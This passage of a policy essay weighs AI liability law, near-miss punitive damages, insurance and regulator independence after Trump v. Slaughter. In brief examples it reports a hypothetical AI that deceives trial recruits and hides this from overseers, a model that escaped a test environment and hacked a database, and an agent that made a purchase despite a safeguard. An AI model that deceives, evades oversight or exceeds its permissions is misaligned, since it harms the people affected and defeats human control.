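5. **The model counts as having the necessary state of mind.** Fraud normally requires intent. The court presumes that the model had whatever intent a person acting in the same way would have had. The developer can offer evidence against this, but it cannot argue that AI systems have no mental states.

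The developer then has to pay, however careful it was, unless it can prove either that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job or that the model merely performed badly, without doing anything that would be wrongful in a person. The second defence largely repeats the third condition. The first makes the bill milder than most strict liability. In effect, the developer would answer for the model much as an employer answers for an employee.

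Dickinson is less troubled by gaps in the law. For accidents in which no one can identify a fault, one option he lists is to leave the law unchanged, because it has never compensated every accident victim.

The Senate bill died on 20 June 2025, three months after a committee recommended holding it for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025). Its sponsors' allies in the House tried again with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), which has no size threshold and would let both users and non-users sue. A committee recommended further study for that bill too on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

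The 2026 version would also give developers new protection, because its two defences would defeat ordinary negligence claims as well. If a medical model met the standard of care for human doctors, its developer would not be liable to a patient the model harmed, even if the developer had carelessly left out a cheap safeguard.

The technology industry opposed the bill anyway. TechNet's *HB 8052* (2026), a letter from a lobby group for about 100 companies, argues that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety. That is not generally true, because a developer that has to pay for every accident saves money by preventing some. The letter is more persuasive about models that anyone can download and modify. A developer could have to pay for harm caused by a stranger's altered copy, as long as the stranger was not negligent. Without the $100 million threshold, that developer might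 be a small research group.

### Damages for near misses

Even strict liability fails if the harm is more than the developer can pay. Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe, courts should charge the developer for that risk through punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation.

He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. The drug then injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that releasing such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. The court would order the developer to pay this amount as punitive damages, or $20 million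 for each participant.

Existing law makes such an award unlikely. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. Here the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts and legislatures both have the power to change these rules.

The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of how likely a disaster was, even though it didn't happen. If the jury put the chance at 1%, the damages would be $10 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk rests on such an estimate, and that a jury is better placed to make it than a regulator was before the release, because the jury knows how a particular system failed. He is probably right that the jury would have better information. But the proposal gives jurors unusual freedom to set an enormous sum, which should worry anyone who fears that courts could be partisan.

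Near-miss damages also depend on the developer being unable to escape the award, so they work best on developers that are very rich but cannot sway the courts. The developer in the last section could defeat any claim by spending $500 million, which it would much rather do than pay $2 billion. The developer with only $2 billion in assets could not pay the full award, because it would owe compensation on top of the $2 billion.

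Weil's proposal also works only if near misses happen and end in court. If only one release in ten led to such a case, the award would have to be $20 billion for the developer to expect to pay $2 billion per release. Weil accepts that it fails where a catastrophe is likely to come without smaller incidents that warn of it.

There have already been warning signs. Ramakrishnan cites an incident, dated July 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's database. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) describes a much smaller case, in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought $31.43 of eggs without a reporter's permission, despite a safeguard against unapproved purchases. Haykel notes that the same failure could have allowed far more expensive purchases. Nobody would normally sue over $31, but punitive damages would give people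 a reason to sue over warning signs that a weak or friendly agency might ignore.

Developers could respond by preventing the small accidents that serve as warnings and leaving the larger danger in place. Weil acknowledged this problem in an online discussion and said that punitive damages should apply only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one. In the drug trial, they would apply if the cheapest remedy was to make the model more honest, but not if it was a simple check on how drug trials recruit volunteers.

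### Do ignorant officials make liability better or worse?

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thinks neither judges nor states are ready to oversee AI through liability. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in ways they don't intend, while society is still working out what responsible development looks like. He also doubts that state attorneys general have the knowledge to oversee complex AI systems. He thinks small companies would suffer most because they can't afford to track dozens of different state laws, and he wants Congress to prevent that fragmentation.

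In a reply eight days later, Weil agrees that governments know little about managing AI risk but thinks this strengthens the case for liability, because liability relies on developers' expertise instead of replacing it with official rules.

This is a good answer to doubts about regulators, but Frazier was writing about judges. In a negligence case, a judge and jury do have to decide whether the developer's precautions were good enough, which is just what Frazier fears. Strict liability spares them that question, so Weil's reply is convincing only if the law adopts it. Even then, courts would have to decide whether the model caused the injury. Under the Rhode Island bill, they might also have to decide how carefully a human would have done the same job. (A later section examines how well judges handle technical evidence.)

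Weil argues that differing state laws are less of a problem under strict liability because it prescribes no precautions that could vary between states. A developer has the same task everywhere, which is to make the model safe enough to justify the risk of paying damages. But states can still disagree about who may sue and which defences count, and Rhode Island's proposal changed on both points within about a year.

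Other critics object that juries overrule expert regulators. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* cites Roundup, a weedkiller that has led to more than 154,000 lawsuits and cost its makers over $10 billion, and asks why juries find dangers in products that regulators consider safe. If the regulators were right about Roundup, much of that money was wasted. But if an agency had cleared a dangerous product as a favour to its maker, the public would need juries that could disagree. People who trust the agency less therefore have more reason to value juries' freedom to overrule it.

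### Lawsuits as a stopgap and a backup

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a smaller role. They would probably choose administrative regulation over tort law for frontier AI if they had to choose. They want lawsuits to fill the gap until an adequate regulator exists, and to support the regulator after that.

This supporting role could be very useful under a partisan government. Courts treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so if an agency refuses to enforce its own testing rule against a friendly developer, people injured by the untested model can still use the rule in court. Courts can also normally find a developer negligent even if it obeyed the rule, so a developer may still be liable when a captured agency has made the rule too weak. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore urge caution about laws that would give developers immunity for complying.

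Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of the three, has since compared kinds of liability at length and defends negligence, with reservations. One reason is that it covers many kinds of carelessness, including a developer's failure to prevent the theft of a dangerous model. Another is that it lets courts take account of a model's benefits to people who never pay for it. For instance, a model that finds software flaws may protect millions of strangers. Strict liability would charge the developer for the harm the model did without crediting the developer for this protection, so the developer might withhold the model.

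Weil argues that governments should subsidise the benefits of AI and still make developers pay for the harm it causes. That is sensible in a well-run country, but a partisan government could give the subsidies to its allies.

Ramakrishnan also wants courts to fix two weaknesses in negligence law. If a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim, because the law rarely requires people to take care not to cause purely financial losses. He would extend the duty of care to AI conduct that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, without other evidence of what the developer did wrong. This second change resembles the Rhode Island bill's test, but a developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful.

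Ramakrishnan's most serious objection applies to liability in general. The fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, since plaintiffs could use the findings against them. This weakens the second step of the case for liability, which counts on developers to use what they know. Near-miss damages could make the problem worse, because a developer's own estimate of the chance of a catastrophe would be strong evidence for a larger award. Ramakrishnan concludes that society urgently needs regulation in advance, with public bodies or neutral outside experts making sure developers look for dangers. He would also keep lawsuits, partly because regulators might be captured or incompetent.

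### What lawsuits can't reach, and how far insurance helps

Some harms never become lawsuits. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Election interference can damage a whole country without giving any one person a claim. Weil concedes that tort law can't handle harms like these and supports other measures, possibly including direct regulation of openly released models.

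Governments can also escape liability. Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that many have legal immunity, and that officials care more about political consequences than about damages. Lawsuits might therefore restrain a company that a partisan government favours but do little to limit that government's own use of AI. Courts may also be unable to collect damages from foreign developers with few assets in the country.

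Delay is a problem even with strong claims. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a case can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and that most claims settle first. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, died by suicide in February 2024. A judge allowed the case to proceed in 2025, and by January 2026 the companies had agreed to settle it along with four related cases. No official had to approve her lawsuit, which is the advantage of private enforcement. But because the companies settled, no court gave a final ruling on how careful the maker of such a chatbot must be.

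Weil would require developers that can't pay damages to carry insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself would not be allowed to release the model.

In the earlier example, the developer had $2 billion in assets and refused to buy a $20 million safeguard against a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. Suppose it had to insure against the full $10 billion. Even if victims sued only half the time, the insurer would pay $50 million on average, and would charge at least that much. If the insurer could check that the safeguard was in place, it could lower the premium by more than the safeguard cost, and the developer would buy it. The insurer would also make its own assessment of the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the developers most eager to release models will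 be those who most underestimate the danger, and an insurer with its own money at stake has a reason to be more careful.

The example assumes that insurers will cover the whole loss. In practice they usually insist on a limit, and they may refuse to cover a catastrophe that has no precedent. If no insurer offered a policy, compulsory insurance would effectively ban every developer without huge reserves. The United States addressed this problem for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy insurance but limited their liability, leaving the public to bear the rest. Weil rejects that model for AI because he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

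Compulsory insurance also restores some of the official discretion that liability was supposed to avoid. Somebody has to decide which capabilities are dangerous and how much cover each model needs. An official who could reduce the required cover for a friendly developer would have much the same power as one who issues licences. A legislature could limit this discretion by writing a formula into the law, such as one based on the cost of training. A formula would be harder to manipulate but crude, since an expensive model is not always a dangerous one.

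## The case for a public regulator protected from political control

Even under a liability system, some official has to decide which models are dangerous, if only to set how much insurance each developer must carry. If governments can't avoid giving someone that discretion, they may do better to build an agency that people can trust with it. Supporters know that a president may try to misuse a regulator. They still want one, with protections that make misuse difficult, because they think it can do things that lawsuits can't.

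### What only a public body can do

A regulator's most important task is to stop a release before it causes irreversible harm. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that anyone can copy to run the model, no court can recall them. If someone then uses the model to start an epidemic, damages can't undo it. A hospital could ask a court to forbid a release, but it would first need to know what the model can do, and it usually has no way to find out. A judge can order a company to hand over its test results only after somebody has brought a case. An agency with the right legal powers can routinely demand them from every developer and compare them with intelligence that no government would show to a private plaintiff.

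A public body can also make all the developers slow down together. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost each of three developers $50 million if they all did it, but would cost a developer that did it alone $400 million, because its customers would move to its rivals. Each might willingly pay $50 million for a safer industry, but none would pay $400 million. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advises President Trump, asked in September 2026 why AI companies need government permission to slow down, as Bolt reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). They don't need permission, but each risks losing customers if it slows down before its rivals do.

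Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a careful company can influence its rivals to some extent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But a developer that can recruit without the practice can ignore it, and only a binding rule would require that developer to adopt it.

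### Khanna's and Amodei's proposals

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants a new federal agency for AI. In *AI for the People*, Khanna (2026) argued that AI must serve humanity rather than the profits of billionaires. He told the Bucks County Beacon that the agency should set safety standards and be stronger than the Commerce Department's existing AI unit. His models were the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress gave members of the two commissions legal protection from dismissal. The FAA never had that kind of independence, since it is part of the Department of Transportation, under a cabinet secretary.

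Amodei also uses the FAA as a model. In 2023 and 2024, he thought binding rules would probably miss the most important risks, so Anthropic supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026, he had decided that the dangers were clear enough to justify stricter laws. His proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require outside experts to test every model above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

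Amodei would limit this power to the four named risks and require the law to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In his summary of the proposal, he doesn't specify how the law would do this. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such safeguards because it has quarrelled repeatedly with the Trump administration, but any developer could need them under a different president.

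His November essay goes further, proposing limits on how fast AI systems may be used to build their own successors and a more general power to control the pace of the most advanced development. Officials would have more discretion under those powers than under a safety test, because they would have to decide how fast is too fast. A partisan president would also be very tempted to use a regulator that could slow down one company and not its competitor.

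### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In October he had made a more specific complaint, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, and Sacks predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He acknowledged that some of its ideas could be reasonable for companies actually at the frontier.

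The threshold is a tenth of the one in Rhode Island's 2025 liability bill, and more companies will cross it each year as computing gets cheaper. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would take half the revenue of a startup that brings in $10 million, giving larger companies the kind of advantage over smaller rivals that Dickinson warned about. Congress could deal with this by regularly raising the threshold or tying it to the capabilities of the leading models.

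The broader charge that Anthropic wants rules that suit itself is harder to judge. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside the company, which would be odd if large developers generally expected to profit from them. A rule can also benefit its author and still be good. But Sacks has identified a weakness in making an agency independent. Protecting it from the president does not protect it from the industry, and if companies did capture it, an elected president would have trouble reforming it.

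### Ball's argument from procedure

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, puts less weight on who runs an agency than on the procedures it has to follow. He wrote Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* just after the administration's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. It describes a hypothetical United States with a large drug industry and no Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company releases a promising drug, a few patients are hospitalized, and officials ban it indefinitely. No law specifies what the company has to fix or whom it can ask to reconsider.

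The real FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons listed in its statute, and it has to explain in writing and in detail what is wrong. The company can appeal within the agency and then go to court. Ball wants Congress to pass a law that limits what both AI developers and officials can do. He stresses that he isn't calling for an "FDA for AI" and doesn't consider the FDA perfect.

Ball thinks politics is good at settling some of the questions AI raises. Anthropic briefly planned to give secretly degraded answers to people using one of its models for advanced AI research, and he thinks nobody needed an audit to see that this was unfair. But judging the severity of a jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards, is a technical matter. White House officials who have to do this have little time or expertise, and they are biased if they already dislike the company. Ball draws on the legal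 scholar Gillian Hadfield, who would let voters and politicians decide how much risk to accept and have specialists determine whether a particular model exceeds that level.

The FDA's commissioner has no special protection from dismissal, so the procedures that Ball admires don't depend on it. This became important in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled out the traditional American way of making a regulator independent.

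### Humphrey's Executor and removal protection

The traditional method was removal protection, a law that lets the president dismiss an official only for stated causes. When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, it gave the five commissioners fixed terms and allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A commissioner could then keep her job even if she refused to drop a case against the president's friend. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, removal protection raises *X*, which measures how hard it is to make an official give up, because it takes away the president's easiest way to hurt her.

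President Franklin Roosevelt tested the law in 1933 by firing William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed his policies. After Humphrey died, his estate sought his unpaid salary in court. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power because its work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Congress later created dozens of commissions with the same design.

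Removal protection kept presidents from dictating Humphrey's decisions, but it couldn't make him impartial. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts that Humphrey got the job after a failed run for the Senate, largely because of his loyalty to the Republican Party, and that he had close ties to the lumber industry, which the FTC had recently investigated.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Trump v. Slaughter

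In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and cited none of the grounds for removal in the statute. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The majority struck down the commissioners' removal protection and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

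Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and makes him responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. A president needs subordinates to do that, and Roberts argued that the president can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found support in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), which upheld a president's right to fire a postmaster. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and Roberts considered all three functions executive.

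That list covers nearly everything an AI regulator would do. According to Roberts, an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. Refusing to let a company release an AI model clearly fits that description. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can't give removal protection to the members of any commission with such powers. The energy and nuclear commissions, two of Khanna's three models for a regulator, are on the dissent's list of agencies likely to lose their independence.

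Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had accepted these commissions. She worried that a president could use the commissions against enemies and "grant favors to allies". She also pointed out that other safeguards depend on removal protection. A law can require a commission to include members of both parties, for example, but a president who can fire members at will can dismiss those from the other party, as Trump did at the FTC. She conceded that neither she nor the majority could be certain how the change would turn out, and thought this uncertainty was a reason to leave the choice to elected politicians.

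Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of her fears. He imagined a company out of favour with the White House that survives an investigation by one agency, then faces a new rule from a second and a prosecution begun by a third. Presidents can now coordinate all of them. Agencies can still judge disputes in-house, he wrote, but now under the White House's control. He wants courts to stop Congress from giving agencies so much power.

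He also pointed out that a power given to an AI regulator is harder for Congress to take back than to create. Congress can create the power by simple majorities if the president signs the bill, but a president who likes the power will veto any attempt to repeal it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. A Congress that trusts today's president with a power to block models would therefore be giving it to his successors too. Congress could avoid this problem by making the power expire after a few years unless a new vote renews it.

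### Is an official who answers to the president more accountable?

Roberts defends presidential control as a form of democracy, because officials who answer to the president answer through him to voters. If a regulator under the president's control does its job badly, people know whom to blame and "whom to fire". Five commissioners appointed by different presidents to seven-year terms can blame one another, and voters cannot remove them.

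He also denies that removal protection takes agencies out of politics, and mocks the idea that it leads to a "promised land of technocratic governance". An agency that doesn't have to fear the president may become more afraid of Congress, which writes its statute and usually its budget. Roberts quotes a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, that makes this point.

For AI, this argument is strong where the decision is about values. Someone has to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept for the sake of better medicine, and it seems right that the decision should change when voters change the government. The argument is weaker for decisions about a single company. Voters choose a president on dozens of issues at once, and few of them will hear that a regulator dropped a test as a favor to a donor. A president in a second term also can't run again. With elections,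 as with lawsuits, the punishment comes after the harm, which is too late for the irreversible accidents that are the main reason to have a regulator.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements. The majority held that she should have had an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond, and that "cause" for removing a governor must be something substantial that shows the governor is unfit for the job. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

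Roberts set the Federal Reserve apart on historical grounds, as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States. The founders had seen what happens when politicians control the money supply, so they let private stockholders choose the First Bank's directors in 1791. Congress did much the same for the Second Bank in 1816. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political meddling would erode a national bank's credit.

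The same could be true of an AI regulator, because a safety approval is worth little to hospitals or foreign governments if they suspect that the company bought it. But the exception depends on having a predecessor from the 1790s, which an AI regulator lacks. Sotomayor asked why the principle should apply only to monetary policy, and what would happen if Congress gave the Federal Reserve new functions. The majority didn't answer, so Congress can't count on making an AI regulator independent by placing it inside the Federal Reserve.

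### Limits on why and how an agency can refuse a model

Most of the remaining legal safeguards do more to stop a president from blocking a model made by a company the president dislikes than to stop a president from allowing a dangerous model made by a friendly company.

Narrow statutory criteria limit the reasons an agency can give for its decisions. American broadcasting law shows what can happen under a broad standard. The Federal Communications Commission grants licences according to "public convenience, interest, or necessity", and Gorsuch recalled that in 2025 its chairman hinted at action against broadcasters over a late-night host's remarks. Under Amodei's list of four risks, an agency couldn't refuse a model because it criticises the president. But an official could still use one of the four as an excuse, since almost any very capable model can help write malicious code. A numerical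 standard, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks that a model may complete, would make such excuses harder, but it would go out of date quickly and miss any danger that the tasks didn't cover.

Published reasons make excuses easier to spot. If a regulator refuses one model that completed 30% of the hacking tasks and approves another that completed 40%, it has to explain why. Officials can still invent a reason, but a judge can test it. In Cook's case, the Supreme Court said courts should ask whether the stated cause really showed unfitness or whether the president just wanted a "more congenial" replacement. Publishing a full explanation could be dangerous, because describing how testers got round a model's safeguards would teach others to do it. The regulator could give the details to the developer and the judge and publish a summary, though the public would then have to take more on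 trust.

A developer can challenge a refusal in court, but the ruling may come too late. Slaughter waited 15 months for a final answer. If a model would earn $100 million a month and overturning a refusal took ten months, the developer would lose $1 billion in revenue despite winning the case, and its rivals would have released better models by then. Judges can reduce the damage with temporary orders, as they did for Cook, but they may hesitate to allow the release of a model that the government calls a threat to national security.

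Courts help much less with favouritism. A favoured developer won't appeal against its own approval, and members of the public may struggle to show they have a right to sue. Judges are also reluctant to make an agency bring a case. Roberts's opinion in *Slaughter* repeats an earlier ruling that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers.

The law can make favours more visible by requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, because an official then has to sign the approval and give reasons. If developers may release a model unless the agency objects, the agency can help a friend by doing nothing, which leaves no decision to challenge. But a hostile agency could block a model that needs approval by never replying, so the law would need a deadline. Officials could still use silence to favour a company if a missed deadline counts as approval, or to punish one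 if it counts as refusal.

Voting rules have similar effects. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority for any action. On a commission of three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would prevent the president's party from blocking a model alone. If the president fired the other party's two members, the commission couldn't act at all. That would help a president whose allies oppose regulation, unless the law required approval before release, in which case his allies couldn't release their models either. The Research Service warns that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act, a serious fault in one meant to stop emergencies.

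### Staff and money

Career civil servants keep their jobs when the government changes, and their superiors normally can't fire them without good reason. If they run the tests, a president who wants a false result has to persuade or bypass many people, any of whom might object or tell a journalist. Congress could strengthen this protection by requiring the staff to sign their findings and the agency's head to explain publicly any decision to overrule them. But the head could still overrule the staff or tell them which companies to test first.

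It's also uncertain how long staff will keep their protection. Gorsuch notes that a 2026 rule put tens of thousands more federal jobs into a category without the usual protections against dismissal. The Supreme Court didn't settle whether Congress may still protect lower-ranking officials, although an 1886 decision allowing it still stands. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was exceptionally broad and made no exception for civil service protections.

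Control over an agency's budget is another way to put pressure on it. Congress doesn't control the Federal Reserve's budget, and an AI regulator could similarly be funded by fees from developers. Legislators then couldn't cut its funding to help a company in their state. But secure funding wouldn't stop a president from giving orders to the agency's head, and it might make those orders harder to resist. Gorsuch regards control of spending as the most important tool Congress still has for influencing how presidents use their delegated powers. After *Slaughter*, an agency with its own income and a head whom the president can fire would gain independence from Congress but not from the president. Fees would also make the regulator depend on a handful of companies for its budget.

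### Publishing the test results

A duty to publish test results for every model is probably the best of these safeguards against favouritism. If a model from a developer the government favours fails a test and the agency approves it anyway, journalists, rival developers and the opposition party can see that. Injured people could also use the results in court. But publication can't stop the release, and it won't deter a president who doesn't mind the criticism.

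The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows why voluntary publication isn't enough. In August 2026, Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary about reports that the unit, which had no permanent head, had stopped publishing some of its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). A statutory duty to publish would have made clear whether the unit was allowed to stop.

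Congress might be able to go further and make the testers independent. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work, and he distinguished the power to investigate and inform from the power to take companies to court. A testing body that reported to Congress might therefore keep its removal protection, as long as it had no power over releases. The president's regulator would make the decisions, and the testers would publish their findings even if the president objected. It is less clear whether such a body could force developers to hand over their models.

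### State agencies

A president cannot fire state officials, so a state agency could keep enforcing an AI law even if a federal regulator had been told to ignore violations. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws that require AI developers to disclose safety information. A developer would also find it harder to get favourable treatment, because it would need allies in several state governments, possibly of different parties.

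But states have political interests too. California's government collects taxes from several of the largest developers and has reasons both to please them and to be seen standing up to them. A state agency is also unlikely to have access to classified intelligence, and although it could punish a company for releasing a dangerous model within the state, it could not stop a release elsewhere.

The greatest threat to state agencies is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Semafor reports that a draft bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would require safety audits and incident reports from developers but would also override state laws on model development for three years. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Londono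 (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill they pass will still have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. That gives Democrats a reason to offer preemption in return for a federal regulator. If they did, authority would pass from state officials, whom the president can't dismiss, to federal officials who could lose their jobs if they displeased him.

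## The case for private standard-setters and auditors under public supervision

If the president can dismiss whoever runs a federal AI regulator, one response is to give that regulator less to do. Elected politicians would still decide how much risk the public should accept, but private organisations would write the technical standards, test the models and audit the developers. A public body would license these organisations and step in if they failed.

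Supporters think government is too slow for the technical work. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out that an industry-funded body can pay for testers without waiting for Congress to fund it each year, and can update its tests as models change.

Supporters of private governance also think government is too political. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball worries about capture by AI companies and about pressure from the many professions that AI threatens. A single federal regulator would give teachers, doctors and lawyers one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review a model's work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly.

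### Hadfield's regulatory markets

Hadfield, whose work Ball draws on, developed an influential version of the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments lack the knowledge to write technical rules for AI, so they leave the job to industry. Companies then end up deciding how much danger the public has to live with. Her "regulatory markets" would return that decision to government:

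1. **Government sets an outcome.** For example, a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than it already is with other tools.
2. **Government licenses several private regulators.** Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. **Every developer covered by the law hires one of them.** The private regulator turns the outcome into detailed requirements and checks that the developer meets them. A developer without a regulator faces penalties.
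4. **Government watches the results.** It can suspend or withdraw the licence of a private regulator that falls short.

Private regulators would compete for clients, which gives them a reason to invent cheaper and better tests. They could be charities or for-profit companies backed by venture capital.

This plan reduces the capacity that government needs but still requires some. Hadfield writes that the plan's integrity "rests entirely on the capacity of government" to oversee the private regulators. She thinks governments can do this because they can judge results without knowing how to produce them, and because there will probably be fewer private regulators than regulated companies.

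Neither reason is strong for frontier AI. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so there might be as many private regulators as developers. Results are also hard to judge when the danger is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a good regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 1% chance. The lax regulator would still have a 95% chance of a clean record after five years. The government could tell the two apart only by examining their tests, which requires much of the expertise the plan was supposed to make unnecessary. The plan works better for frequent harms, such as crashes by driverless cars.

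Hadfield has separately proposed a registry that would help officials learn about advanced models. Developers would register their most advanced models and tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested them and what risks they know about. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. A partisan government could abuse that power, so the law would need to limit when officials could use it.

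### Ball's certificates in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball borrows the idea of competing private bodies but makes participation voluntary. Under his proposal, a developer that earns a certificate can't be sued in tort when somebody else misuses its model. If criminals used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital would normally have no claim against the developer.

| | Hadfield | Ball |
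|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | Every developer the law covers | Developers that choose to |
| **Who licenses the private bodies** | Government | A commission of agency heads and political appointees |
| **Who pays them** | Developers, with help from investors or donors | Private funders; the fees are left open |
| **Who checks the developers** | The private regulator | The private body, once a year |
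| **Who can punish a developer** | The private regulator, by ending its good standing | The private body, by ending its protection |
| **Who can punish a private body** | Government, by withdrawing its licence | The commission, by withdrawing its licence |

The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from the developer's own use of the model. It also leaves consumer protection and civil rights laws in place.

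Ball supports the protection because he thinks AI will be as basic to the economy as electricity or the telephone. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone. He also expects plaintiffs to sue whichever company has the most money. When a little-known Chinese startup, Monica AI, built an agent called Manus partly on one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic was the easiest target for anyone the agent might harm, even if Anthropic had done little wrong.

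The comparison with phones is weaker for a model that supplies skills the criminal lacks, because a phone company doesn't teach its customers how to commit fraud. A developer can also train a model to refuse some requests.

Still, the bargain could produce safeguards that lawsuits alone would not. The developer in the earlier example had $2 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being sued after an accident. A 1% chance of a $10 billion accident cost it only $10 million on average (1% × 50% × $2 billion), so it refused to buy a $20 million safeguard. Suppose the accident would come from a criminal's misuse, and the developer also expects to pay $30 million over other misuse that no safeguard can prevent. If a private body required the safeguard as a condition of its certificate, the developer would join, because it would spend $20 million to escape $40 million in expected claims.

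Under this bargain, people harmed by the other misuse would lose claims worth $30 million. If the developer expected only $10 million in claims, it would not spend $20 million to escape them, so it would stay out. Certifiers can therefore require little of developers where courts are weak, unless customers insist on a certificate. Ball expects companies that buy AI to value certificates.

He also responds to the worry that developers will pick the most lenient certifier. If the commission withdraws a certifier's licence, all its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong, so careful developers have a reason to avoid a lax certifier that also serves careless developers.

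### Gadinis and the history of accounting standards

On 14 September 2026, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, took the post as a warning about what any federal AI regulator would become. He noted that since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss the head of almost any agency. The leading proposals in Washington all ultimately relied on an official whom the president could dismiss.

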